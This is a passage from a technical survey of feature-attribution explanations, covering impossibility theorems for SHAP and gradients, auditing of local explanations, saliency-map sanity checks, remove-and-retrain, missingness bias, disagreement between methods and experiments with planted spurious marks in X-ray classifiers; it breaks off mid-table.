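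This objection affects which scientific tasks can serve as target use cases in Chen and colleagues' framework. Their example from biology is to check whether the differences between clusters of cells agree with what scientists already know about cell types. The objection does not apply to that task because the standard of success comes from outside the model. If the task were to discover which genes cause a disease, researchers would have to alter the genes and observe the result before they could tell whether the explanation was right.

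## What theorems show about the limits of explanations

In 2021, Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study the eligibility rules of cancer drug trials, and took a value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues cite this study as an example of how people use feature attribution. Readers take a zero score to mean that the feature doesn't matter, and a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. Neither interpretation is reliable in general for SHAP, integrated gradients, or any other method that is both complete and linear.

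Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. Completeness means that the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output, or minus the average output if the baseline $\mu$ is a whole dataset. Completeness therefore ties the scores to the model's outputs at the baseline, which may be far from the input being explained, while people often want to know what happens close to that input.

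### Opposite models with the same score

Suppose two models, $f$ and $g$, each have a single feature. Both output 5 at the input $x=0$ and 0 at the two equally weighted baseline points, −1 and 1. Completeness then requires the feature's score to be 5 − 0 = 5 for both models.

The models can take any values between those three points. Suppose $f$ falls linearly from 6 to 4 as the feature goes from −0.1 to 0.1, $g$ rises linearly from 4 to 6 over the same interval, and straight lines connect both to a value of 0 at −1 and 1. At the input, $f$ has a slope of −10 and $g$ a slope of 10. Someone who wants a slightly higher output should lower the feature under $f$ and raise it under $g$, but the score of 5 does not indicate which.

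The reverse also happens. Raising $f$ to 5 at both baseline points while leaving it unchanged between −0.1 and 0.1 drops the score from 5 to 0, although the output near the input falls as steeply as before.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in a rich enough class of models, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. They assume first that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest, which a single training example there can provide. They also assume that the class contains models that combine the chosen local behaviour with linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks that use the ReLU function meet this second condition, because every such network computes a function made of linear pieces. Linear models do not meet it, since they have the same slope everywhere, and their scores do reveal the behaviour.

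To say what "no better than guessing" means, they treat the user's question as a statistical test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature near $x$, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the scores, $\Phi(f,\mu,x)$, and rejects the null hypothesis with probability $h(\Phi)$. If $\mathcal F^{(0)}$ and $\mathcal F^{(1)}$ are the sets of models that fit the two hypotheses, then

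$$\mathrm{Spec}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F^{(0)}}\big[1-h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\big],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F^{(1)}}h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))$$

Specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. In the example, a user who sees a score of 5 rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $\tau$ whether the model is $f$ or $g$. Specificity is therefore at most $1-\tau$ and sensitivity at most $\tau$, so their sum can't exceed 1. A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets a sum of exactly 1. The theorem extends this limit to every complete and linear method and every way of reading its scores.

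The word "lowest" makes this a demanding standard, because a test that works on every model but one still fails it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also analyzed an average case using the simple models $ax^n-x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the score at $x=1$ has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the models. For instance, with $a=1$, $n=2$ and a baseline with mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the slope there is 1 but the score is −0.6.

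### Trained networks, and asking the model directly

Training doesn't pick models at random, so the same team ran experiments on five tabular datasets (wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and computed attributions for 20 test examples. One task was to say whether raising or lowering a feature gave a higher output, and the other was to say whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To get the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example with one feature shifted by up to 10% of its range, and ran the network on all of them.

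SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks and no better on others. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the tasks there concerned single pixels, ten per image. Few people need to know what one pixel does, so the image results are weak evidence about heatmaps that people read by region.

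The tabular results are harder to dismiss because they come from ordinary trained networks, but they concern small changes. SHAP is better suited to showing what happens when a feature goes all the way to its baseline value. In the example, the output drops by exactly 5, the feature's SHAP score. With several features, the score is an average over different settings of the other features, so even this reading can fail, as it did for the loan applicant whose income score was −20.

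*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) responds to the theorem by noting that the tests concern a whole neighbourhood, whereas a SHAP score describes one point, and that SHAP scores from across the neighbourhood would settle the tests easily. This is correct, but it gives up on using a single explanation as a guide to the model's behaviour nearby. By completeness, the scores at each point add up to the output there minus a constant, so anyone who has the scores for every point in the neighbourhood could have collected the outputs instead.

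Collecting the outputs is what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. To find out whether a model ignores a feature, one can vary the feature at random within the range of interest and watch for a change. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit, a change of size $\varepsilon$ somewhere in a range of length $\delta$ has to show over a stretch of inputs around it, and $n$ random queries detect it with

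$$\mathrm{Spec}=1,\qquad \mathrm{Sens}=1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries reach a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, each query has a $0.4^{10}$ chance of success, or about one in 10,000, and the team estimates that 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 queries. They also prove that no method that uses only queries can do much better in the worst case.

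If the engineer with the X-ray classifier already suspected the tag, she could test it with far less effort by painting over it and running the classifier again.

### What an explanation rules out

A reader may not have a particular question in mind, and may just want to learn something about the model. Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation teaches such a reader anything at all. The reader starts with a class $\mathcal F$ of models that the real one might belong to, such as all decision trees. Learning the prediction at $x_0$ narrows the class, and learning the explanation $\mathcal E$ may narrow it further:

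$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad \mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}$$

Here, an explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one model consistent with the prediction. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but trivial.

Being informative takes more. Draw a random sample $S$ of inputs and list every combination of outputs that the remaining models could produce on it. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, there is some chance that it shortens the list:

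$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\big)>0$$

The gradient of a small decision tree is a non-trivial explanation that is still uninformative. A tree's output is piecewise constant, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. Learning that the gradient is zero at $x_0$ rules out trees with a step exactly there, which makes the explanation non-trivial. But for each tree ruled out, a tree with the step moved slightly to one side remains possible and gives the same outputs on the sample, so the reader learns nothing about the model's predictions.

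Whether a method informs depends on how complicated the model might be:

| Explanation | Informative for | Uninformative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Linear functions; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients; functions with a bounded slope that changes at a bounded rate | All polynomials; all differentiable functions; functions with a bounded slope that may change at any rate |
| SHAP, marginal version | Decision trees of bounded depth | Trees of any depth; additive models whose curves are trees of any depth |
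| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of bounded depth | Trees of any depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | Trees of any depth | None of the classes examined |
| Counterfactual that is merely some input with the other label | Trees of bounded depth; functions that change at a bounded rate, if the reader also learns the score at the counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |
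| Counterfactual that is provably the nearest one | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | None of the classes examined |

The proofs of the negative results all change a model only in very small regions to make it fit both the prediction and the explanation. For gradients, it is enough to change the model in a ball around $x_0$ too small to contain a sample point. SHAP depends on more of the model, namely its average output and its outputs at all inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. But a tree of unlimited depth can put each sample point in a leaf so small that it contains none of those inputs, so the tree can produce any outputs on the sample without changing the SHAP scores.

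Perfect anchors and nearest counterfactuals avoid this limit because they establish the model's label throughout a region. If the nearest input with another label is two units away, every input closer than that has the same label as $x_0$. Counterfactual search software usually can't establish that it has found the nearest one, so the counterfactuals people receive in practice belong in the weaker row.

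Adding more explanations doesn't help, as long as their number is finite (and, for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap). This undercuts the common practice of averaging SHAP scores over many cases to describe a whole model, at least as a source of guarantees. However, Günther and colleagues count a model as excluded only if a reader can rule it out with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could make some models much less probable than others.

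The first row of the table seems to conflict with a result of Bilodeau and colleagues, who found that gradients are always reliable for questions about a small enough neighbourhood. In their proof, the size of that neighbourhood depends on the model's behaviour, so a reader can't tell how small it must be without knowing how fast the slope can change.

### What a limit on complexity restores

If we know a limit on a model's complexity, an explanation at one input also tells us about nearby inputs. Suppose the slope at an input is 10 and changes by at most 20 per unit of distance. Then the output is rising everywhere within half a unit. Or suppose a classifier's score changes by at most 2 per unit, and the score at a counterfactual is −0.4, where negative scores mean rejection. Then every input within 0.2 of the counterfactual is also rejected. Without such a limit, the counterfactual gives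 us the label of only one input. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest whose prediction switches back a very short distance from the counterfactual.

The theorems don't rule out explanations working on trained models, if training happens to produce fairly simple functions. They prove that a class contains misleading models, but not how often training produces one. In the tabular experiments, gradients did well on several datasets, which suggests that simplicity helps some methods, but nobody could have predicted which datasets those would be. To rely on an explanation, a reader needs a stated and justified limit on how complex the model's function is, which a good accuracy score doesn't provide.

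These limits matter more when the reader cannot check the explanation. A developer who gets a misleading explanation while debugging can run the model on a few more inputs and discard it, but a rejected loan applicant who spends a year acting on a counterfactual has no such check. Günther and colleagues make a similar distinction, accepting explanations as a heuristic for exploring data or debugging code but objecting to them in high-risk uses where people expect them to be reliable.

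A limit on complexity restores some information, but it may not be the information the reader wants. In the one-feature example, $g$ is the mirror image of $f$, so any limit on slope or curvature that allows one also allows the other, and the score still doesn't show which way to move. Günther and colleagues present informativeness as a minimum requirement, and their framework doesn't measure how much information an explanation provides or what that information is.

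Explanations can be misread even for linear models, which are completely described by their slopes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical connection to the target. Suppose the brightness of the lungs on an X-ray reflects disease plus the exposure setting, and the brightness of the background reflects the exposure alone. The best model subtracts the background brightness from the lung brightness, so the background gets a substantial importance score although it is unrelated to disease. This score correctly describes the model and misleads only readers who take it as evidence about the disease.

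### Checking explanations from outside

So far we have assumed that the provider of the explanation is honest. But a company that screens job applicants has reasons to make its decisions look fair, and it controls both the model and the explanation software. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether applicants could detect dishonest explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive.

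They describe a local explanation as a region $R_x$ around the input together with a simple classifier $g_x$ that is supposed to imitate the model there. An anchor fits this description directly, and LIME and gradient methods fit it if one reads them as linear classifiers that hold nearby. SHAP doesn't fit, because it names no region. The local loss is the share of cases in the region where the imitation is wrong:

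$$L(E,f,x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\big[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\big]$$

The auditor chooses a tolerance $\gamma$ and tries to estimate what share of all explanations have a local loss of at least $\gamma$. This requires several cases from the same region, and regions can be small. If $\lambda$ is the share of the population in the smallest region, the number of cases required grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that with too few cases, every auditor errs at least a third of the time on some model and explanations. They also prove that a simple procedure succeeds when the auditor has enough cases.

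A modest sample would be enough for the loan anchor "low income", which covers half of all applicants, but it may not be enough for high-dimensional data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a dataset of three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, where the model gives the middle sphere one label and the other two the opposite label. A linear explanation at a point on the outer sphere either covers a large region and is wrong on at least a sixth of it, because a flat boundary can't follow the curve, or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. With 20 features, that is one case in 1.2 billion. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) further supports the negative result for anchors.

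The spheres are artificial, and the paper doesn't measure the size of regions on real data. For images, it judges their size from the explanations, which look so specific to one picture that they could hardly apply to another. The auditor is also unusually weak, since it sees only random cases. An auditor that could choose its own inputs could place many of them in a single region, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a trustworthy audit needs someone with more access to the model.

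*ExpProof* (2025) describes a different approach, a cryptographic system that would stop a bank from making explanations up. The bank commits once to a fixed set of model weights without revealing them. With each decision, it sends the customer an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the explanation from those weights with the agreed version of LIME. The proof discloses nothing else about the weights. The system would not make an honestly computed explanation informative, and the results of Günther and colleagues apply even when the provider is honest.

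### Two copies of the same feature

Suppose a lender's data contains both annual and monthly income, and the annual figure is always twelve times the monthly one. One model uses only annual income, another uses only monthly income, and both give every applicant the same score. The scores alone don't determine which feature is more important.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's own importance scores do. A stable ranking is the same for every model in the class, so retraining doesn't change it. A complete ranking decides every pair, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP scores.) In the lender's case, a complete ranking has to put one income column above the other, say annual above monthly.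 If the ranking is also stable, it does so for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the model that uses only monthly income.

The argument takes four lines and needs only one premise, that the class contains models that rank the two features in opposite orders. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirmed that the conclusion follows from this premise, but it can't confirm that the premise holds for a given dataset. The premise clearly holds for exact duplicates when training treats the columns alike and involves some randomness. It may fail for features that are merely correlated, because one may be more useful than the other and rank higher in every model.

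Caraker and colleagues also give formulas for how lopsided the scores get, but these are much rougher. For gradient-boosted trees, which add many small trees one after another, their basic formula predicts that at a correlation of 0.9 a model will use the favoured feature about 5.3 times as often as its partner. In their simulations, the ratio was 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. They also mistakenly describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. The theorem is about methods that have both properties, and SHAP is one such method.

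A survey of 77 public datasets measured how often rankings change in practice. It trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each dataset with different random seeds, ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value, and examined pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one such pair appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. This happened in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more.

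The headline figure counts a whole dataset as unstable if even one pair is unstable, and a dataset with 30 features has 435 pairs, some of them between features that hardly matter. According to the paper, the true share is probably higher because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair, but the paper gives two different figures for the chance of detection, 32% and 60%. The results for individual pairs are more informative. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and two retrained models disagreed 48% of the time about which mattered more. For mean radius and mean perimeter, which have a correlation of 0.99, they disagreed 28% of the time, so even a very high correlation doesn't always bring disagreement close to 50%.

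*Signal or noise?* reports a similar result for neural networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds all performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52.

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training 25 or more models and averaging their SHAP scores. Duplicate columns then get about the same score and tie in the ranking. That is probably the better answer for a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease. But someone checking a particular model before use needs to know what that model does, and the average doesn't show this. If the lender's deployed model uses only monthly income, the average would still give both income columns about equal weight. The lender couldn't tell from it that an error in the monthly column changes decisions while the same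 error in the annual column has no effect.

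## Automatic checks of whether an explanation reflects the model

The theorems concern whole classes of models, but a developer usually has one trained network and a heatmap that looks sensible. An easy way to test the heatmap is to erase what the network has learned and see whether the heatmap changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a procedure that researchers still use.

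They computed heatmaps for a trained network, then replaced the weights of its top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers. They recomputed the heatmaps for the same images and measured how similar they were to the originals. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. One similarity measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

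Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM (the product of Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM) barely changed, even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps. The rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to zero almost immediately when they included them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and reported that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the scrambling.

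In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, because there is no real pattern to learn. Its Guided Backpropagation map of a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit as evidence for the prediction.

These results are a problem because an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in an image, produces similar pictures without using any model. The tag on the engineer's X-rays has sharp edges, so a method that behaves like an edge detector could highlight it whether or not the classifier relies on it.

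Adebayo and colleagues traced part of the effect to the design of convolutional networks. In a network with a single small filter, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the neighbouring units are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map even if the filter's weights are random. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input have a further problem, because an image multiplied by random numbers often remains recognisable.

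### Objections to the scrambling test

Integrated gradients pass or fail depending on whether one keeps the signs, so the choice of similarity measure matters. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a deeper problem with SSIM, another measure that the 2018 study used. SSIM compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch, and one of its factors is

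$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within the patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in common networks resemble noise, so part of their success may have nothing to do with how well they describe the model.

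Binder and colleagues also objected to randomising layers from the top down. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, whether trained or random, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer. In one such network, the scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores after the researchers randomised a layer. A faithful explanation should change little when the model's output does.

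This objection no longer holds once every layer is random, and Guided Backpropagation's maps looked the same even then. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) explain that result differently in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network's map may highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight, and the correct map highlights it too. They added rectangles and circles to such images, then trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps looked different from the random network's.

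Their evidence is only example maps compared by eye, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model altogether. The 2018 result supports the narrower conclusion that, on ordinary images with one central object, a Guided Backpropagation map looks much the same whether or not the network has been trained. Such a map therefore gives a developer little evidence about what the network learned.

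Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version scrambles the network from the bottom up and, to remove noise from the heatmaps, averages each one over 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison. Gradient methods did worse under this version, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest gap between methods on one network shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so the noise that averaging removes seems to explain only a small part of the original differences.

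The other version drops the comparison between maps. It measures the entropy $\xi$ of the explanation, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values, and calculates how much it rises from the original explanation $e$ to the explanation $\hat e$ of the fully scrambled network:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

None of the ten methods was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the older comparison of maps but reports it for a completely scrambled network, which avoids the problem with the order of layers.

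### Deleting the important features

Another kind of check changes the input instead of the model. In a deletion test, software removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how quickly the model's score falls. The faster it falls, the better the explanation is rated. When Binder and colleagues ran such a test, replacing patches with blurred copies, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat both plain gradients and integrated gradients. It had ranked below both in the scrambling test.

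Deletion tests have to replace the deleted pixels with something, and the resulting image may be unlike anything in the training data. The model's score may then fall because the image is unusual, even if the deleted pixels were unimportant.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. A standard ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet pictures correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. A new network trained on such pictures reached 63.53% on them. Most of the useful information was still there, and the original network had failed because it had never seen pictures like these.

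Their remedy, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. If the explanation is good, accuracy should fall because the new network cannot replace the deleted information. They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that deliberately put the useless features first. Without retraining, deletion quickly reduced accuracy, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve useless features were gone.

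On three large image datasets, gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of pixels, and no better than a simple edge filter. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Averaging the squares of those maps or taking their variance (VarGrad) did far better than a random ranking.

Retraining creates a new problem because the test no longer examines the original model. Suppose a heatmap correctly shows that the X-ray classifier relies on the tag. ROAR would delete the tag and train a new classifier, which could learn to use the lungs and be right just as often. It could also learn from the blank corner, which would identify the images from Hospital A. In both cases accuracy would hardly fall, so the correct heatmap would get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features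 can hide a fall in accuracy and recommend deleting several amounts of each image, but that wouldn't help if the lungs alone are enough to classify the images accurately.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that this weakness can also raise an explanation's score. In a simplified version of the paper's proof, the label copies the first of two coin flips, but a bad model relies on the second. A correct explanation therefore points to the second coin. Deleting that coin leaves the label perfectly predictable, so the explanation gets the worst possible score. An explanation that always points to the first coin, whatever the model does, gets the best possible score.

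They then blurred real heatmaps, which cannot add any information about the model. Blurring improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce ROAR's confounds. This is probably because blurring makes the tests delete connected regions, which are harder to reconstruct from their surroundings than scattered pixels. On one set of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels was deleted and 28% when a random rectangle of the same total area was deleted. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, so the shape of the deleted areas may account for some of that success.

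### Missingness bias

Explanation methods that delete parts of the input, such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, have the same problem when they compute their scores. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the resulting distortion missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out random patches of ImageNet pictures, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which resemble the pattern of black squares more than the original subject. With a quarter of the picture masked, the predictions were already largely unrelated to what remained visible.

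The bias also affected the explanations. When LIME explanations were computed with eight different fill colours, their top patches agreed across colours hardly more than random selections would. In a deletion test without retraining, deleting patches in the order given by the network's own LIME explanations flipped its predictions about as fast as deleting them in random order.

Vision transformers avoid much of this bias. They process an image as patches, so software can leave some out instead of painting over them. With patches left out this way, a transformer's explanations clearly beat random ones. Training a ResNet on masked images also reduced the bias, but both solutions require control over how the model is built or trained.

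Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a cheaper correction that leaves the model's weights alone. Their example is a classifier that detects a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when one masks irrelevant areas, although the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without masking:

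$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{masked}}\,\|\,p_{\text{intact}})=\sum_c p_{\text{masked}}(c)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{masked}}(c)}{p_{\text{intact}}(c)}$$

If a model classifies half of the intact scans as healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.37. A value of zero means masking leaves the class frequencies unchanged.

The correction, MCal, replaces the model's raw class scores $z$ with $Wz+b$. It fits $W$ and $b$ to pairs of intact and masked inputs, so that the corrected prediction for the masked input matches the original prediction for the intact one. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, it often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the architecture did, although retraining worked better on the brain scans. LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected brain-scan model scored better on an automatic test of whether the top-ranked features were enough to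 preserve the prediction.

The resulting explanation describes the corrected model, so it reliably describes the original only if the correction removes an artefact and changes nothing else. This is hard to verify because MCal learns to repeat the original diagnosis even when the mask covers the tumour. Restoring the usual proportion of tumour predictions would lower the measured bias even if the corrected model used the visible patches no better. Accuracy on masked inputs did improve, which is somewhat reassuring.

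### When methods disagree

Developers who cannot tell which method to trust may run several and compare. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They expected the methods to agree on which features mattered most, the order of those features and the direction of each one's effect. They accepted differences in the numbers themselves, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

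Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. The last column below applies them to an invented case in which one method's top three features are, in order, debt (+), income (−) and age (+), and another's are income (−), debt (+) and age (−).

| Measure | What it reports | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that both lists contain | 1 |
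| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two orders, for chosen features | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features in the same order | 2/3 |

They compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a network that classifies news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 when both scored patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 on single pixels. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, agreement on the top five features was relatively high, but two lists of five features picked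 at random from the seven would share 71% of their features on average.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in what the methods measure, not from flaws in them. On the tabular data, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the product of gradient and input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. This is expected, because the first pair measures slopes, while the second multiplies slopes by the size of the input or its distance from a baseline. A developer who knows which quantity the task requires can use that to choose between the pairs.

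Few practitioners seem to choose that way. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. When Kernel SHAP was one of the two methods, participants chose it 66.7% of the time. In 86% of responses about how they resolve such conflicts in their own work, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know. The sample is small, but a preference for SHAP is worrying if the question is how small changes affect the output, because SHAP did little better than guessing on such questions in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues.

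*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training models so that explanation methods agree more on them. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement doesn't show that the explanations reflect the model, because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### What a pass rules out

Adebayo and colleagues proposed their tests as a way to reject methods, and passing one removes only one reason to reject a method. A method that produced fresh random noise for every network would pass the scrambling test. Gradients pass it too, yet they did worse than random in ROAR, and Günther and colleagues showed that they can be uninformative about complex models. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the scrambling test is too weak to separate most existing methods, and suggest asking which method works better for a given task.

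Even a perfect score on all these checks would show only that an explanation is faithful, not that it is useful. Because Grad-CAM passes the scrambling test, the engineer can assume that its map of an X-ray depends on what the classifier learned. But she still doesn't know whether the map highlights the corner when, and only when, a classifier relies on the tag, or whether she would recognise the problem if she saw it. To find out, testers need to use classifiers for which they already know whether each one relies on the tag.

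## Planted faults in image and tabular models

Testers can build such classifiers themselves, much as in the tennis racket example. They add a mark to the training images of one class, check that a network trained on these images has learned to use the mark, and see whether explanations distinguish this network from one that doesn't use it. In addition to planted shortcuts, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) covers wrong training labels, damage to the model's parameters and contaminated inputs at test time.

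Testers need to check that a network relies on a planted correlation, because networks don't always learn the correlations in their training data. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) used COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with an outline around each object, to build training sets in which one object nearly always appeared with another. For 5 of the 13 pairs, the networks lost little or no accuracy on test images where the two objects were independent, so they had hardly relied on the second object.

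Most of these experiments use images. For tabular models, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports that people who saw SHAP scores or an additive model detected data faults better than people who saw LIME or only predictions.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The best-known experiment of this kind tests whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer in nearly the same position as the one with the pneumonia classifier, except that her network detects knee arthritis.

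The researchers used three tasks: sorting X-rays of hands into five stages of development, grading arthritis in X-rays of knees, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task they marked one class with a small text tag or a pattern of stripes, which are easy to see, or with a blurred background, which is not.

To verify that a network relied on the mark, they defined a spurious score. Let $j$ be the marked class and $x$ an image without the mark that the network $f$ assigns to some other class. The score is the probability that adding the mark moves the image into class $j$:

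$$\text{score}=\Pr\big[f(x\text{ with the mark})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big]$$

If adding the tag to 100 such X-rays moves 90 of them into the marked class, the score is 0.9. A network counted as faulty if it had a score above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three marks and every class.

They tested four attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Using SSIM, the patch-by-patch measure of similarity from the 2018 scrambling test, they made three comparisons:

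- **Known signal:** the faulty network's heatmap of a marked image, against an ideal heatmap that highlights only the mark. A high value is good.
- **Unknown signal:** the faulty network's heatmap of an unmarked image, against a normal network's heatmap of the same image. A high value is bad, because nothing in the heatmap would alert the engineer.
- **False alarm:** the normal network's heatmap of a marked image, against the faulty network's. A high value is bad, because the normal network looks faulty too.

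By their rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and above 0.75 high similarity. The results for hand X-rays were:

| Method | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
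| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

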